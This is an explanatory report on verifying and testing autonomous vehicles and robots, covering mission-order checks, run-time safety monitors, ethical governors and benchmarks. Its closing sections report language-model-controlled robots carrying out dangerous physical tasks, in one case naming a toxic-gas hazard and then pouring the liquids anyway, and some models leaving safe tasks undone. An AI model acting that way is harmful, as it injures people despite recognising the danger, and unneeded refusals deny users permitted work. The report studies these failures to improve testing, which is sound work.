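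**Executable composition** means that the order contains only tasks and constraints that the operator can trust this particular vehicle to handle. The patrol boat must be able to approach a vessel, recognise whether it has succeeded, and notice in time that it is about to enter the zone. The ontology can record that the boat has these abilities, but tests of the boat must establish whether it does. If somebody records an ability that the boat lacks, the order will still pass the check.

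The first two conditions concern the order, and a careful planner can meet them at a desk. The third makes the operator's responsibility depend on the work of designers and testers. If the boat's radar software reports the wrong distance, it would be unfair to blame only the officer who approved a correct order.

### Checking a program that makes its own choices

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, who helped translate the Highway Code into program statements, have also worked with colleagues on a different kind of vehicle, whose top-level software is an "agent" that chooses what to do based on its current beliefs and goals. They use model checking to examine what the agent can decide under every combination of beliefs in the model.

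A patrol boat might have four yes-or-no beliefs: whether it knows where the protected ship is, whether the target is in the zone, whether the radio works and whether it has enough fuel. That gives 16 combinations at each decision and over a million sequences across five decisions. A model checker can handle this because many sequences lead to the same situation, which it needs to examine only once.

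The result of a check depends on the exact property the engineer specifies. A dangerous program would pass a check that "the boat never approaches while it believes that the target is in the zone". A boat that has lost the protected ship from its radar may hold no belief about the zone, so it could approach without violating this property. The property "the boat approaches only while it believes that the target is outside the zone" forbids that approach.

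Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted, as well as what it did. A car may break the speed limit because it has stored the wrong limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Correcting the stored limit would fix the first problem, but the law may or may not accept a deliberate choice to speed. The paper notes that drivers in Germany may not exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations. An agent with explicit beliefs and goals can record why it sped, whereas the NPS graph records only which phase ended and how, unless the designer adds a reason.

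The NPS approach is probably better for the patrol boat because its missions are short and a naval officer can read the whole order. An agent is more useful when there are too many situations to draw, as on a busy road, but the person responsible then has to trust the model checker and the properties someone chose to check. Neither method checks whether the vehicle's beliefs are true.

### What the group tried in simulation and at sea

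By August 2020, Brutzman and colleagues had run the eight-phase Sailor Overboard mission on a computer, with a person supplying the outcome of each phase, and had laid out all four missions in their simulator. They wrote that they still needed to demonstrate the full method on every mission, and listed automatic testing of every choice as future work. In a 2021 summary, they reported that they had demonstrated the concepts in tests and simulation and were preparing for field experiments.

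Phoenix and Aries went to sea, but without the ethical constraints or the third outcome. Their voyages are good evidence that a vehicle can carry out a mission in phases, but they provide no evidence that it can detect at sea that it is about to break a constraint and then take the right branch.

The newest work on the Naval Postgraduate School project page dates from March 2022. One paper, written with researchers from the defence company Raytheon, describes the same combination of command language, ontology and simulation as a possible foundation for certifying robots. In another, Brutzman and Blais warn that people tend to measure what they know how to measure and then draw overly broad conclusions. This warning applies to mission orders too, because counting the paths through a graph is much easier than measuring how often a vehicle reports "success" when it has failed.

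### What a consistent order leaves unproved

Even if the patrol boat's order passes every check, the boat could enter the zone because its radar misidentifies a fishing boat as the protected ship (a perception error) or because it turns away too late in a strong current (a control error).

The order can also rest on a false assumption. Perhaps the planner assumed that the protected ship would stay at anchor, but it sailed an hour before the patrol boat arrived. The boat could then follow its order perfectly, pass 200 m from the ship and log a successful mission.

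Planners can reduce this last risk by writing their assumptions into the order as preconditions. For example, the boat might begin its approach only if its radar shows the protected ship within 100 m of the expected position, and treat any other result, including no reading, as an exception. Planners can then check before launch that every path to the inspection includes this step. The ship may still move after the boat has checked, so the boat has to keep measuring the distance throughout the approach.

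## Enforcing limits while the vehicle is moving

The patrol boat's main software plans routes, reads the radar and avoids traffic. It may include a neural network, and nobody can check in advance what it will do in every situation. Checking the 500 m limit is far simpler and takes only a distance, a speed and some arithmetic. Engineers can therefore assign this check to a run-time monitor, a separate component that tracks the boat and takes over when the boat is about to break the limit.

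### How a monitor works

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a more capable one. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns it into requirements. ASTM is an international standards body, engineers call the document F3269, and ASTM lists the 2021 edition as the active one. The committee wrote it for unmanned aircraft, but the same parts would work on a boat:

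| Part | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| Complex function (untrusted) | The main software, which normally steers |
| Input manager (trusted) | Checks that sensor readings are possible and agree with each other |
| Safety monitor (trusted) | Compares the distance to the protected ship with a threshold |
| Switch (trusted) | Connects either the main software or the recovery function to the engine and rudder |
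| Recovery function (trusted) | Brakes to a stop |

"Untrusted" means that nobody has shown the software to meet aviation standards, though it may still be very good. A person can also fill this role.

The standard distinguishes two limits. The "predefined bound" is the 500 m limit that the boat must never cross. The monitor acts earlier, at a "trigger threshold". The monitor has worked if the boat crosses the threshold but stops at 510 m, and has failed if the boat reaches 499 m, regardless of what the main software was doing. Testers should also count how often the boat crosses the threshold, because ASTM advises designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed main system.

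The monitor and the recovery function must both work wherever the boat operates. If heavy rain cuts the radar's range to 600 m, a monitor that has to act at 700 m won't work, and the boat must slow down until it needs less room, or stay in harbour. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted parts must be checked as thoroughly as the main software would have been without them. This still saves work because the trusted parts are much smaller.

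The Department of Defense guide uses a broader term, "deterministic checkpoint", for any point where a person or a program can review what the vehicle is about to do. In a supervised system, the plan goes ahead unless the reviewer intervenes, whereas in a semi-autonomous system it needs the reviewer's approval. Both a run-time monitor and a watch officer can serve as checkpoints. If an officer spends ten seconds reading a screen, the boat travels 150 m in that time at 15 m/s, so the officer is better suited to approving the start of an inspection and the monitor to enforcing the distance.

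### Where the patrol boat must brake

Suppose the boat is heading straight for a stationary protected ship at 15 m/s and can brake at 0.75 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 225 ÷ 1.5 = 150 m. Reading the radar, making the decision and starting to brake take 2 seconds, during which the boat travels another 30 m. The measured distance to the ship could be wrong by 20 m.

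switching distance = 500 + 150 + 30 + 20 = 700 m

A boat that can turn away within 50 m could wait longer, but a full stop is easier to predict in a crowded channel.

If the ship is approaching at 5 m/s, it covers 110 m during the 22 seconds that the boat needs to react and stop, so the monitor must act at 810 m for the boat to stop 500 m away. The ship would still be approaching, however, and the boat would be inside the zone a moment later. Stopping is therefore not a safe state here, so the recovery function has to continue into reverse. If the boat can accelerate backwards at the same 0.75 m/s² until it is retreating at 5 m/s, it needs about 17 m more, which raises the threshold to 827 m.

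A fixed threshold of 700 m would also block permitted work. At 5 m/s the boat needs only 17 m to stop and 10 m for the delay, so with the 20 m for position error it could safely come within 547 m of a stationary ship. ASTM allows a threshold that changes with the situation, but warns that the recalculation may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back to the main software. If it did so at 701 m, the software might steer straight for the ship again, and control would switch back and forth every few seconds. Waiting until the vehicle is farther from the ship, perhaps 750 m, would prevent this.

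### When an assumption is wrong

Each number in the calculation is an assumption about the boat or its surroundings. The table shows what happens with a 700 m threshold when one assumption is wrong, the others hold, and the position error is the full 20 m allowed for.

| Assumption | Reality | Distance when the boat stops |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 0.75 m/s² | Brakes at 0.5 m/s², with a heavy load | 425 m |
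| Delay of 2 s | Delay of 5 s, because the computer is busy | 455 m |
| Position error of at most 20 m | Error of 50 m | 470 m |
| No current | Current of 1 m/s towards the ship | 478 m and shrinking |
| Ship is stationary | Ship approaches at 5 m/s | 390 m and shrinking |

Every row shows a violation, even though the monitor's software has no faults and meets its specification. Engineers therefore have to measure braking and delay in the worst conditions that the operational design domain allows, including a full load and the largest permitted waves.

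A boat can also pass the test when an assumption is wrong. If the position readings happen to be exact, the unused 20 m margin gives the boat another 1.3 seconds at 15 m/s. A monitor with a delay of 3.3 seconds instead of 2 would then still stop the boat at 500 m, and the tester would not notice the error. The log should therefore record each delay and braking rate as well as the final distance.

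### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented monitor in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots. In F3269's terms, the pilot is the untrusted complex function. Pilots who black out, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path meets the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

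In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor repeatedly radioed "recover," but the student could not hear or obey. The aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet before the system pulled it out, less than four seconds from impact.

Preventing the crash is only the third priority. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, lists the design criteria in order:

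1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

The first means the system should act only when it is reasonably certain it won't make things worse. The second matters because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a pilot whose aircraft keeps pulling up during attack runs will probably switch the system off.

Skoog's test plan therefore included a separate series of flights for nuisance activations, which are recoveries that nobody needed. The series went from structured runs to unstructured flying and an operational assessment. The plan's main measure was "available reaction time", the seconds between the start of the recovery and the last moment a recovery could still work. A long time suggests that the system acted too early, and a time below zero means it acted too late to prevent a crash. Skoog prefers to measure time rather than distance because 500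 feet above the ground is comfortable in a shallow descent but fatal in a steep dive. To protect the crew, the first runs left at least 4 seconds, and later runs reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5.

According to Shapiro, the testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The evidence on nuisance activations is encouraging but weaker, because it is one person's account of one flight. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes a Lockheed engineer who saw none on the last flight, even when the aircraft was low enough to kick up dust.

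Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. The figures may differ only because the pages were written at different times. Both pilot counts exceed the ten lives the Air Force had expected to save over the F-16's remaining service life. The system has been on the F-35 since 2019, and the US Navy will start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

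To calculate a success rate from a count of saves, an evaluator would also need the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't, and the flying hours to compare different periods. Pete Mapes, the Air Force doctor who revived the programme in 2003, told Shapiro that the Air Force study he was given was unusable because it "did not have denominators".

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, measured both kinds of error in a NASA version for small civil aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated situations, the system prevented 98.5 per cent of crashes. They then ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 ordinary flights, and in over 30 per cent of them it would have taken control unnecessarily, especially near airports. Some of these false alarms occurred during practice landings, and some came from errors in the data, such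 as a wrong recorded altitude. Even so, an aircraft that pulled up by itself on nearly one flight in three would be unusable.

The method would also suit the patrol boat. An engineer could run the monitor on recordings of hundreds of lawful patrols and count how often it would have braked.

A pilot can cancel an Auto GCAS recovery at any time, so the system gives strong protection but does not enforce an absolute prohibition. The patrol boat should not copy this feature; its main software must have no way to cancel the braking.

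### Monitors for learned controllers

Monitors are attractive for controllers that learn from data because their checks do not depend on how the controller makes its decisions. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposed using a learned component as F3269's complex function. The component could still behave unexpectedly, but the monitor would stop that from affecting safety.

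The standard also lists easier upgrades as a benefit, since engineers can change the complex function with less new certification work. The more cautious Department of Defense guide warns that if a machine keeps learning after engineers have validated its decisions, the validation no longer holds, and that the vehicle must not use what it has learned until someone validates it. The caution is justified because a monitor covers only the limits built into it. After an update, a patrol boat could still stay outside the 500 m limit but start cutting across the bows of fishing boats.

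Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer kind of monitor, called Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI pilot can fly. Guardrails takes over gradually, whereas an ordinary monitor switches abruptly from one controller to the other.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current position and speed. The aircraft counts as safe if it could make that turn without breaking any limit. Its margin is the smallest margin at any point in the simulated turn, so an aircraft well inside the permitted area can still have almost no margin. As the margin shrinks, a number λ rises from 0 to 1. At 0 the pilot's commands pass through unchanged, at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces them, and in between Guardrails mixes the two.

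In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 test points on five flights and tried to break the limits. In one test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700. The pilot pushed towards both, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot flew straight at a virtual fence. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot kept trying to bank towards the fence.

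Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points. However, when the pilot pulled hard against a 4 g limit, the measured force exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded slightly late to a command that was within the limit. This is harmless at 4 g, but it is a violation under the rule that an "always" limit is scored by its worst moment. The engineers should have set the command limit a little lower to allow for the lag.

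The tests are good evidence that the method works on a fast, full-sized aircraft. They are weaker evidence that it works with learned controllers, because no AI pilot flew any of them. A hostile human pilot is a reasonable substitute, but software can change its commands much faster than a human can, perhaps in patterns that no test pilot would try. Gradual mixing is also hard to reconcile with F3269, which requires exactly one source of commands at any moment.

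### Choosing between several actions

A monitor with only one recovery action can make a situation more dangerous. For example, if a tanker is following the patrol boat closely, braking at 700 m could cause a collision. The boat would do better to compare several actions before choosing.

The roboticist Alan Winfield designed a "consequence engine" for this purpose. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) illustrates it with a robot and a person walking towards a hole. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each available action and scores the result for both of them: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least bad for the person. In this example, it would step into the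 person's path, because a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10.

Winfield and his colleagues tested a version of this with an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and used other e-pucks as the "humans". The robot never fell into the hole. With one human in danger, it diverted the human every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs, both in 9 per cent and neither in about 42 per cent. The results depended on sensor noise, which human moved first and whether the robot had time to reach them.

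Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the engine as a program that model-checking software could examine in full. They replaced the floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but could not prove that no human ever fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human. They also proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall.

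The safe-path condition exempts the robot in many cases. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and whenever both humans were then in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second one, so it never had to choose between them. A different first move might have let it help either. The proof covers only the rebuilt program on its grid, not the e-pucks' software, which combined its scores differently.

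*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reports that a later version of the engine, for a humanoid robot, ran every few seconds. On the patrol boat, a three-second interval could add 45 m to the switching distance. Nallur also warns that a single typing error in the scores could reverse the robot's priorities. If the score for a fall were entered as 1 instead of 10, the robot would avoid the collision and let the person fall. A consequence engine also needs a model of everything around it, so it is much harder to check than a monitor that compares two numbers. One solution is to let the engine choose the action and keep a simple monitor as a backup.

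### The ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor applies a similar arrangement to weapons. The main software proposes an attack, and the weapon can't fire until the governor approves it. The governor approves an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

Suppose an armed version of the patrol boat detects a hostile boat. No rule forbids attacking it, but the mission order doesn't require an attack either, so the governor would block the shot. A distance monitor has the opposite default and allows everything except crossing the limit.

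The second condition gives some protection when a planner forgets a prohibition, because the governor still blocks any attack that no obligation requires. But a broad obligation such as "destroy all hostile boats" removes most of that protection. If the planner has also forgotten to prohibit attacks on crews who surrender, the governor would allow such an attack. Tests should therefore include lawful targets that no obligation covers and obligations that are far too broad.

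Nallur notes that this type of governor can report which constraint blocked an action, which is useful in a log. But he doubts that designers can write constraints for two central principles of the law of war: distinguishing military targets from civilians, and keeping harm proportionate to the military gain. He thinks no known governor could judge proportionality. Arkin and colleagues write that these principles take the form of specific prohibitions, permissions and obligations, which engineers can express in deontic logic. Both may be right, since logic can represent "never attack a civilian vessel" exactly, but the vehicle needs another way to establish whether a vessel is civilian.

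### When the rule depends on what an object is

Auto GCAS avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to recognise anything. It uses GPS and a stored terrain map, and treats all terrain as a hazard. The patrol boat's limit applies to one particular ship, so its software has to identify that ship. If the software labels a fishing boat as the protected ship, the monitor will keep the patrol boat 500 m from the fishing boat but let it pass 100 m from the real protected ship.

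The input manager can reject a compass heading of 400 degrees or a ship that appears to jump 2 km in a second, but it can't be relied on to catch a mislabelled fishing boat, because the boat's readings are plausible. Luckcuck notes in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that object recognition methods are often statistical, so some errors will remain however carefully engineers check the rest of the system.

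A monitor that checks the main software helps only if it is independent. Suppose the main software mislabels one ship in 1,000. If the monitor uses the same label, it repeats the mistake and adds no protection. If it has its own camera and mislabels one ship in 100, both would be wrong about once in 100,000 ships, provided their errors are unrelated. Fog can easily cause both to fail at once, so the real rate would be higher.

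Keeping 500 m from every vessel would be more cautious, but then the boat could never inspect one. A workable compromise is to treat each vessel as protected until two separate sources, such as the vessel's position broadcast and a person looking at the camera image, show that it isn't. Most identification failures would then cause false refusals instead of violations.

Human checks can also fail. A monitor that relied on the remote assistant in Austin to identify the school bus would have let the Waymo taxi drive past it.

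## Designing the tests

Engineers can't test the patrol boat in every situation it might meet. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a basic problem of the field, because autonomous systems work in too many situations for exhaustive testing to be the main proof that they are correct. Engineers also can't model conditions that nobody anticipated, and even in ordinary conditions it is hard to write down what counts as "reasonable" behaviour.

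A limit on accident rates is hard to test before cars are on the road. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To collect enough data to check this, the manufacturer would have to run unverified cars on those highways for a long time.

Since 2024, researchers have become much better at testing clear-cut cases. They now run robots through thousands of matched scenes and use software to determine from the recorded positions whether harm occurred. They have made less progress on debatable cases, partly because the new tests mostly leave those out.

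### Paired cases

Suppose two vessels lie near the protected ship, A at a distance of 800 m and B at 300 m. The tester runs this scene twice from identical starting conditions, once with the order "inspect A", which is permitted, and once with "inspect B", which is forbidden. The boat passes the pair if it inspects A and refuses to inspect B. A boat that always obeys or always refuses gets half of the runs right but passes none of the pairs.

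*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested driving software that takes instructions in plain language. Each pair of tests used the same simulated scene and changed only the instruction, for example from turning left to going straight, where both were safe. In 93.2 per cent of the successful runs, the car failed when given the other instruction. Most of the successes are therefore weak evidence of obedience, because the car may have done what it would have done anyway.

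*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that needs the same movement, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot instead of a power socket, so that testers can tell refusal from inability. It records whether the robot approaches ("attempt"), reaches a point where the harm is nearly irreversible ("commit") and finishes ("success"), so a robot that drops the object at the last moment still counts as having committed.

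The patrol boat's commit point is the last place where it could still stop outside the 500 m zone around the ship. At 15 m/s the boat needs 180 m to react and brake, so the commit point is 680 m from the ship. If the boat passes that point at full speed and stays out of the zone only because the ship happens to move away, the run should count as a near miss.

A third vessel, C, lies 450 m from the ship, so the boat should inspect it from the far side without entering the zone or refusing. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) included such cases in a test of AI models that control a simulated robot arm. The models found the safe way in 55 per cent of trials when they gave a single answer, but in only 29 per cent when they controlled the robot step by step.

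### Settling the right answers first

The test oracle needs an expected response for every case before the first run. A lawyer, a navigator and an engineer could each write these responses separately and then compare them. For example, the ship's position broadcast might put it 300 m from vessel A while the boat's radar shows 800 m. Going ahead, refusing and asking the control entity are all defensible. If the three experts agree on asking, that becomes the expected response. If they can't agree, testers can run the case and record what happens, but they shouldn't score it.

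Testers should also check that designers set their thresholds before evaluation. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) describe a driving system in *Jev with Foresight* that estimates the probability that a passenger's command is unsafe. The system refuses the command at 0.8 or above and holds it for clarification between 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers fixed both thresholds before any evaluation, so they could not tune them to the test commands.

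Testers should also test the oracle. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote software that checks from simulated positions whether a household robot has caused harm. They first left the robot idle, and the software reported no harm in any scene. When they then forced every task to its end state, it reported harm in all 91 hazardous scenes and in none of the 12 safe ones. Three people also watched 100 recorded runs, and their majority verdict matched the software's on 98. A tester could check the patrol boat's oracle in the same way by placing the boat at 510 m and 490 m and checking both verdicts.

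Using a language model as the judge is riskier. Alt used one to score written answers and checked 50 of its 12,658 verdicts by hand. Alt agreed with 48, but both disagreements were among the only three answers the model had marked as unsafe.

### A matrix for the patrol boat

The tester next varies the conditions around each pair. Six of them matter most for the patrol boat:

- **Sender:** the watch officer, the planning program or the commander, each of whom is the control entity when giving the order.
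- **Sensors:** clear, heavy rain, or a GPS position that is 20 m off.
- **Link:** good, delayed by 10 seconds, or broken for 20 seconds.
- **Timing:** B is 300 m from the ship from the start, or drifts there from 800 m during the approach.
- **Wording:** the standard phrase or a different one with the same meaning.
- **Deception:** none, or a false broadcast that puts the ship 1 km farther from all the vessels.

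Dangers that arise late in a task deserve attention because AI models seem to look for danger mainly at the start. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), models controlled a physical robot, and only 12 of their 214 safety refusals came after the task had begun. Wording matters most for vehicles that take spoken orders. *Vision and Language* (2026) warns that passengers speak unclearly and that a small change in their words could alter a car's path without them noticing.

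The list deliberately omits forged orders. The boat should reject a forgery whatever its content, so rejecting a forged order to inspect B would not show whether the boat had checked the distance. Testers should try forgeries separately, using orders to inspect A, so that the signature is the only reason to reject them. For a similar reason, the link breaks for less than 30 seconds, the point at which the boat would give up its task.

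The six conditions give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 scenes, or 432 runs with the two orders. If most faults come from one condition or from two acting together, the tester can instead choose scenes that include every pair of values at least once. Nine are enough:

| Scene | Sender | Sensors | Link | B reaches 300 m | Wording | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer | Clear | Good | Late | Different | True |
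| 2 | Officer | Rain | Delayed | At start | Different | False |
| 3 | Officer | GPS error | Broken | At start | Standard | True |
| 4 | Program | Clear | Delayed | At start | Standard | True |
| 5 | Program | Rain | Broken | Late | Standard | False |
| 6 | Program | GPS error | Good | At start | Different | False |
| 7 | Commander | Clear | Broken | At start | Different | False |
| 8 | Commander | Rain | Good | At start | Standard | True |
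| 9 | Commander | GPS error | Delayed | Late | Standard | True |

The test set needs at least nine scenes to cover every pairing of the three senders with the three sensor conditions. The tester runs each scene once with an order to inspect A and once with an order to inspect B, for a total of 18 runs, or 27 if C is included. Each run must be repeated enough times to demonstrate the error rate the tester has chosen.

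The nine scenes leave out many combinations of three conditions. For example, none has B drifting towards the ship in heavy rain while messages are delayed. That could easily cause a violation, because both the boat and anyone trying to recall it would detect the drift late. A tester who suspects that a missing combination could cause a violation should add it by hand.

### From simulation to supervised service

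| Stage | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Decisions in thousands of scenes, including collisions | Anything the simulator models wrongly |
| Real hardware in a simulated world | Delays and crashes on the boat's own computers | Currents, spray and real radar echoes |
| Closed range | Real braking, turning and sensing | Rare conditions and ordinary traffic |
| Supervised service | Situations nobody thought of staging | What the boat would have done if the supervisor had not stepped in |

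In the second stage, engineers connect the boat's computers to a simulator that feeds them artificial radar and GPS signals. The computers steer as if they were at sea, and the simulator moves a virtual boat in response. Another weakness of supervised service is that real commanders rarely give forbidden orders, so a year of ordinary patrols may provide almost no evidence about whether the boat would refuse them.

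A simple simulator is a good place to start testing. Luckcuck cites a study in which researchers used one to reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But they already knew which bugs they were looking for, so the study doesn't show that the simulator would have found them before the field test.

To check a simulator, the tester writes down the simulator's prediction before each range run, then compares the predicted and actual closest approach, turning time and verdict. Suppose the simulator predicts a closest approach of 540 m and the boat comes within 515 m. Both results are passes, but the simulator overestimated the distance by 25 m, so every simulated pass between 500 and 525 m is doubtful. Engineers can correct the simulator, but they have to check the correction against range runs not used to make it.

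Sun and colleagues ran the same dangerous tasks in simulation and on a physical robot. When models controlled the gripper's position, they refused 19 per cent of tasks in simulation and 18 per cent of 612 real trials. When they controlled the joint angles, they refused 31 per cent in simulation and 41 per cent of 252 real trials. Part of that gap came from one model that refused to put a screwdriver in a toaster in half of its real trials. No model refused that task in simulation. Testers should compare results scene by scene, because totals can hide such differences.

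### Injecting faults

To inject a fault, a tester makes one part of the vehicle give wrong, late or no output. Suppose the patrol boat is heading for the protected ship at 15 m/s, and the tester freezes the radar distance at 710 m for 10 seconds. The monitor brakes at 700 m, so it does nothing while the boat covers another 150 m. When the radar reading starts updating again, the boat is 560 m from the ship and needs 180 m to react and stop, so it stops 380 m away. To prevent this, the input manager has to detect within about a second that the radar reading has stopped changing while the boat is moving.

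Testers first run the scene without the fault, then repeat it with the fault introduced at a recorded time. The log must show that the false reading reached the software, because otherwise the boat could pass without having faced the fault. It should also record how long the boat took to detect the fault, what it did and whether it recovered. Testers start with single faults, then try pairs, such as a frozen radar and a broken link. They can unplug an antenna on the range, but should test a jammed rudder at full speed only in the simulator.

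Fault injection can also help locate a weakness. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe a simulator that can replace a drone's own image recognition with perfect or deliberately degraded results. If the patrol boat still enters the zone when it receives perfect information about every ship, its decision or control software is at fault.

### Searching for failures and sampling typical use

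Software can search for failures by trying to reduce the boat's margin. It runs a scene, changes the current, the ship's course or the moment of a fault, and keeps the changes that bring the boat closer to the zone. The margin might fall from +120 m to +40 m and then to −30 m, which is a violation. This usually takes far fewer runs than finding the same failure by chance.

But a search can't show how often the boat fails in service. The software selects scenes likely to cause violations, so 20 violations in 200 searched runs don't mean the boat would break the rule on 10 per cent of its patrols. To estimate that rate, testers have to draw scenes at random, in the proportions found in service. A thousand such patrols without a violation are good evidence that violations are uncommon in those conditions, but they may not include a single case in which a strong current coincides with a sudden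 turn by the ship.

The two methods work best together. If a search finds that the boat fails half the time in exactly that case, and records show that the case occurs on one patrol in 500, that failure alone would cause about one violation per 1,000 patrols. The matrix doesn't give a rate either, because it weights rain and clear weather equally however often it rains.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

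*Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), from the US military's research agency DARPA, invited teams to build benchmarks for autonomous weapons that measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to handle it. The programme funds the tests and does not develop weapons. It has two 12-month phases, the second of which is optional.

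Each team breaks down the Department of Defense's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things software can measure. It then generates scenarios of increasing difficulty and connects the system under test through "test ports", which expose intermediate results as well as the final decision. A test port could show whether the patrol boat refused to inspect B because it measured 300 m or because it had mistaken B for the protected ship.

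DARPA's target for coverage, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can assess correctly, is 80 per cent in the first phase and 95 per cent in the second. Its target for repeatability, the share of slightly varied trials that give the correct readiness level, is 68 per cent in the first phase and 95 per cent in the second. The first repeatability target is low, because a benchmark could meet it while giving the wrong level in nearly a third of trials. In the second phase, a government team can collect field data to calibrate the simulators.

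In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. Saab leads a team with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes its joint work with the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the time, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

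DARPA does not appear to have published results for the whole programme. The most informative result so far is REBAR, which Diller and colleagues developed with DARPA funding at Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania and other organisations. REBAR uses the Falcon simulator from Duality AI, which announced that it was supporting Kitware's ASIMOV team (Duality AI, 2025).

REBAR divides the five principles into 135 measurable items. Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searches for military targets, using 215 configurations that varied factors such as the number of civilians and their distance from the target. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, so it would have passed a test of mission success alone. However, it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in scenarios with a low difficulty score. The researchers concluded that it should not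 operate where bystanders are likely.

The scores need careful reading. Each item takes the difficulty of its easiest condition, so spotting a vehicle in thick fog and light rain counts as easy because of the light rain. This avoids overstating a drone's success but can make a failure look worse than it was. A failed item also drops out of the readiness score and lowers only a separate confidence figure. In a worked example, failing an easy item raises the score from 30 to 50 and lowers confidence from 100 to 66 per cent, so an official who looks only at the score would prefer the worse run.

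### Robots and vehicles steered by language models

Some robots now take their orders through vision-language models, which process images and text together. Several recent benchmarks test whether such models refuse dangerous physical tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks and models | Dangerous tasks | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt | 11 laboratory and household tasks, 6 models | Carried out in 14% of chat trials and 47% with a simulated arm | With step-by-step control, two GPT models left 20% and 28% undone, the others 9–12% |
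| Chang and colleagues | 91 hazardous household scenes, 12 models | 37% ended in harm, 27% in a safe refusal and 35% in other failures | 12 scenes, to detect false refusals |
| Sun and colleagues | 5 tasks, 7 models | Refused in 73% of text requests and 18–25% of simulated robot trials | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 pairs of tasks, 4 models | Carried out more often as the models got better at safe tasks | A safe twin for every task |

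A model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to what it does with a robot. In Alt's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out 2 per cent of the dangerous tasks in chat and 80 per cent with the simulated arm. Only the three models whose weights anyone can download showed such an increase. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 per cent with no trend, and the two GPT models never exceeded 10 per cent. With only 11 tasks, the figures for single models are rough, but the overall increase appeared in every task.

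It is less clear whether the models fail to notice the danger or notice it and carry on. Alt found that the models had pointed out the hazard before 73 per cent of their unsafe actions. One model noted that mixing two liquids would release a toxic gas, then poured them anyway. Chang and colleagues found that in about half of the harmful runs the models never mentioned the hazard or the victim. Part of the difference may be because Chang's models wrote down their thoughts only after choosing an action.

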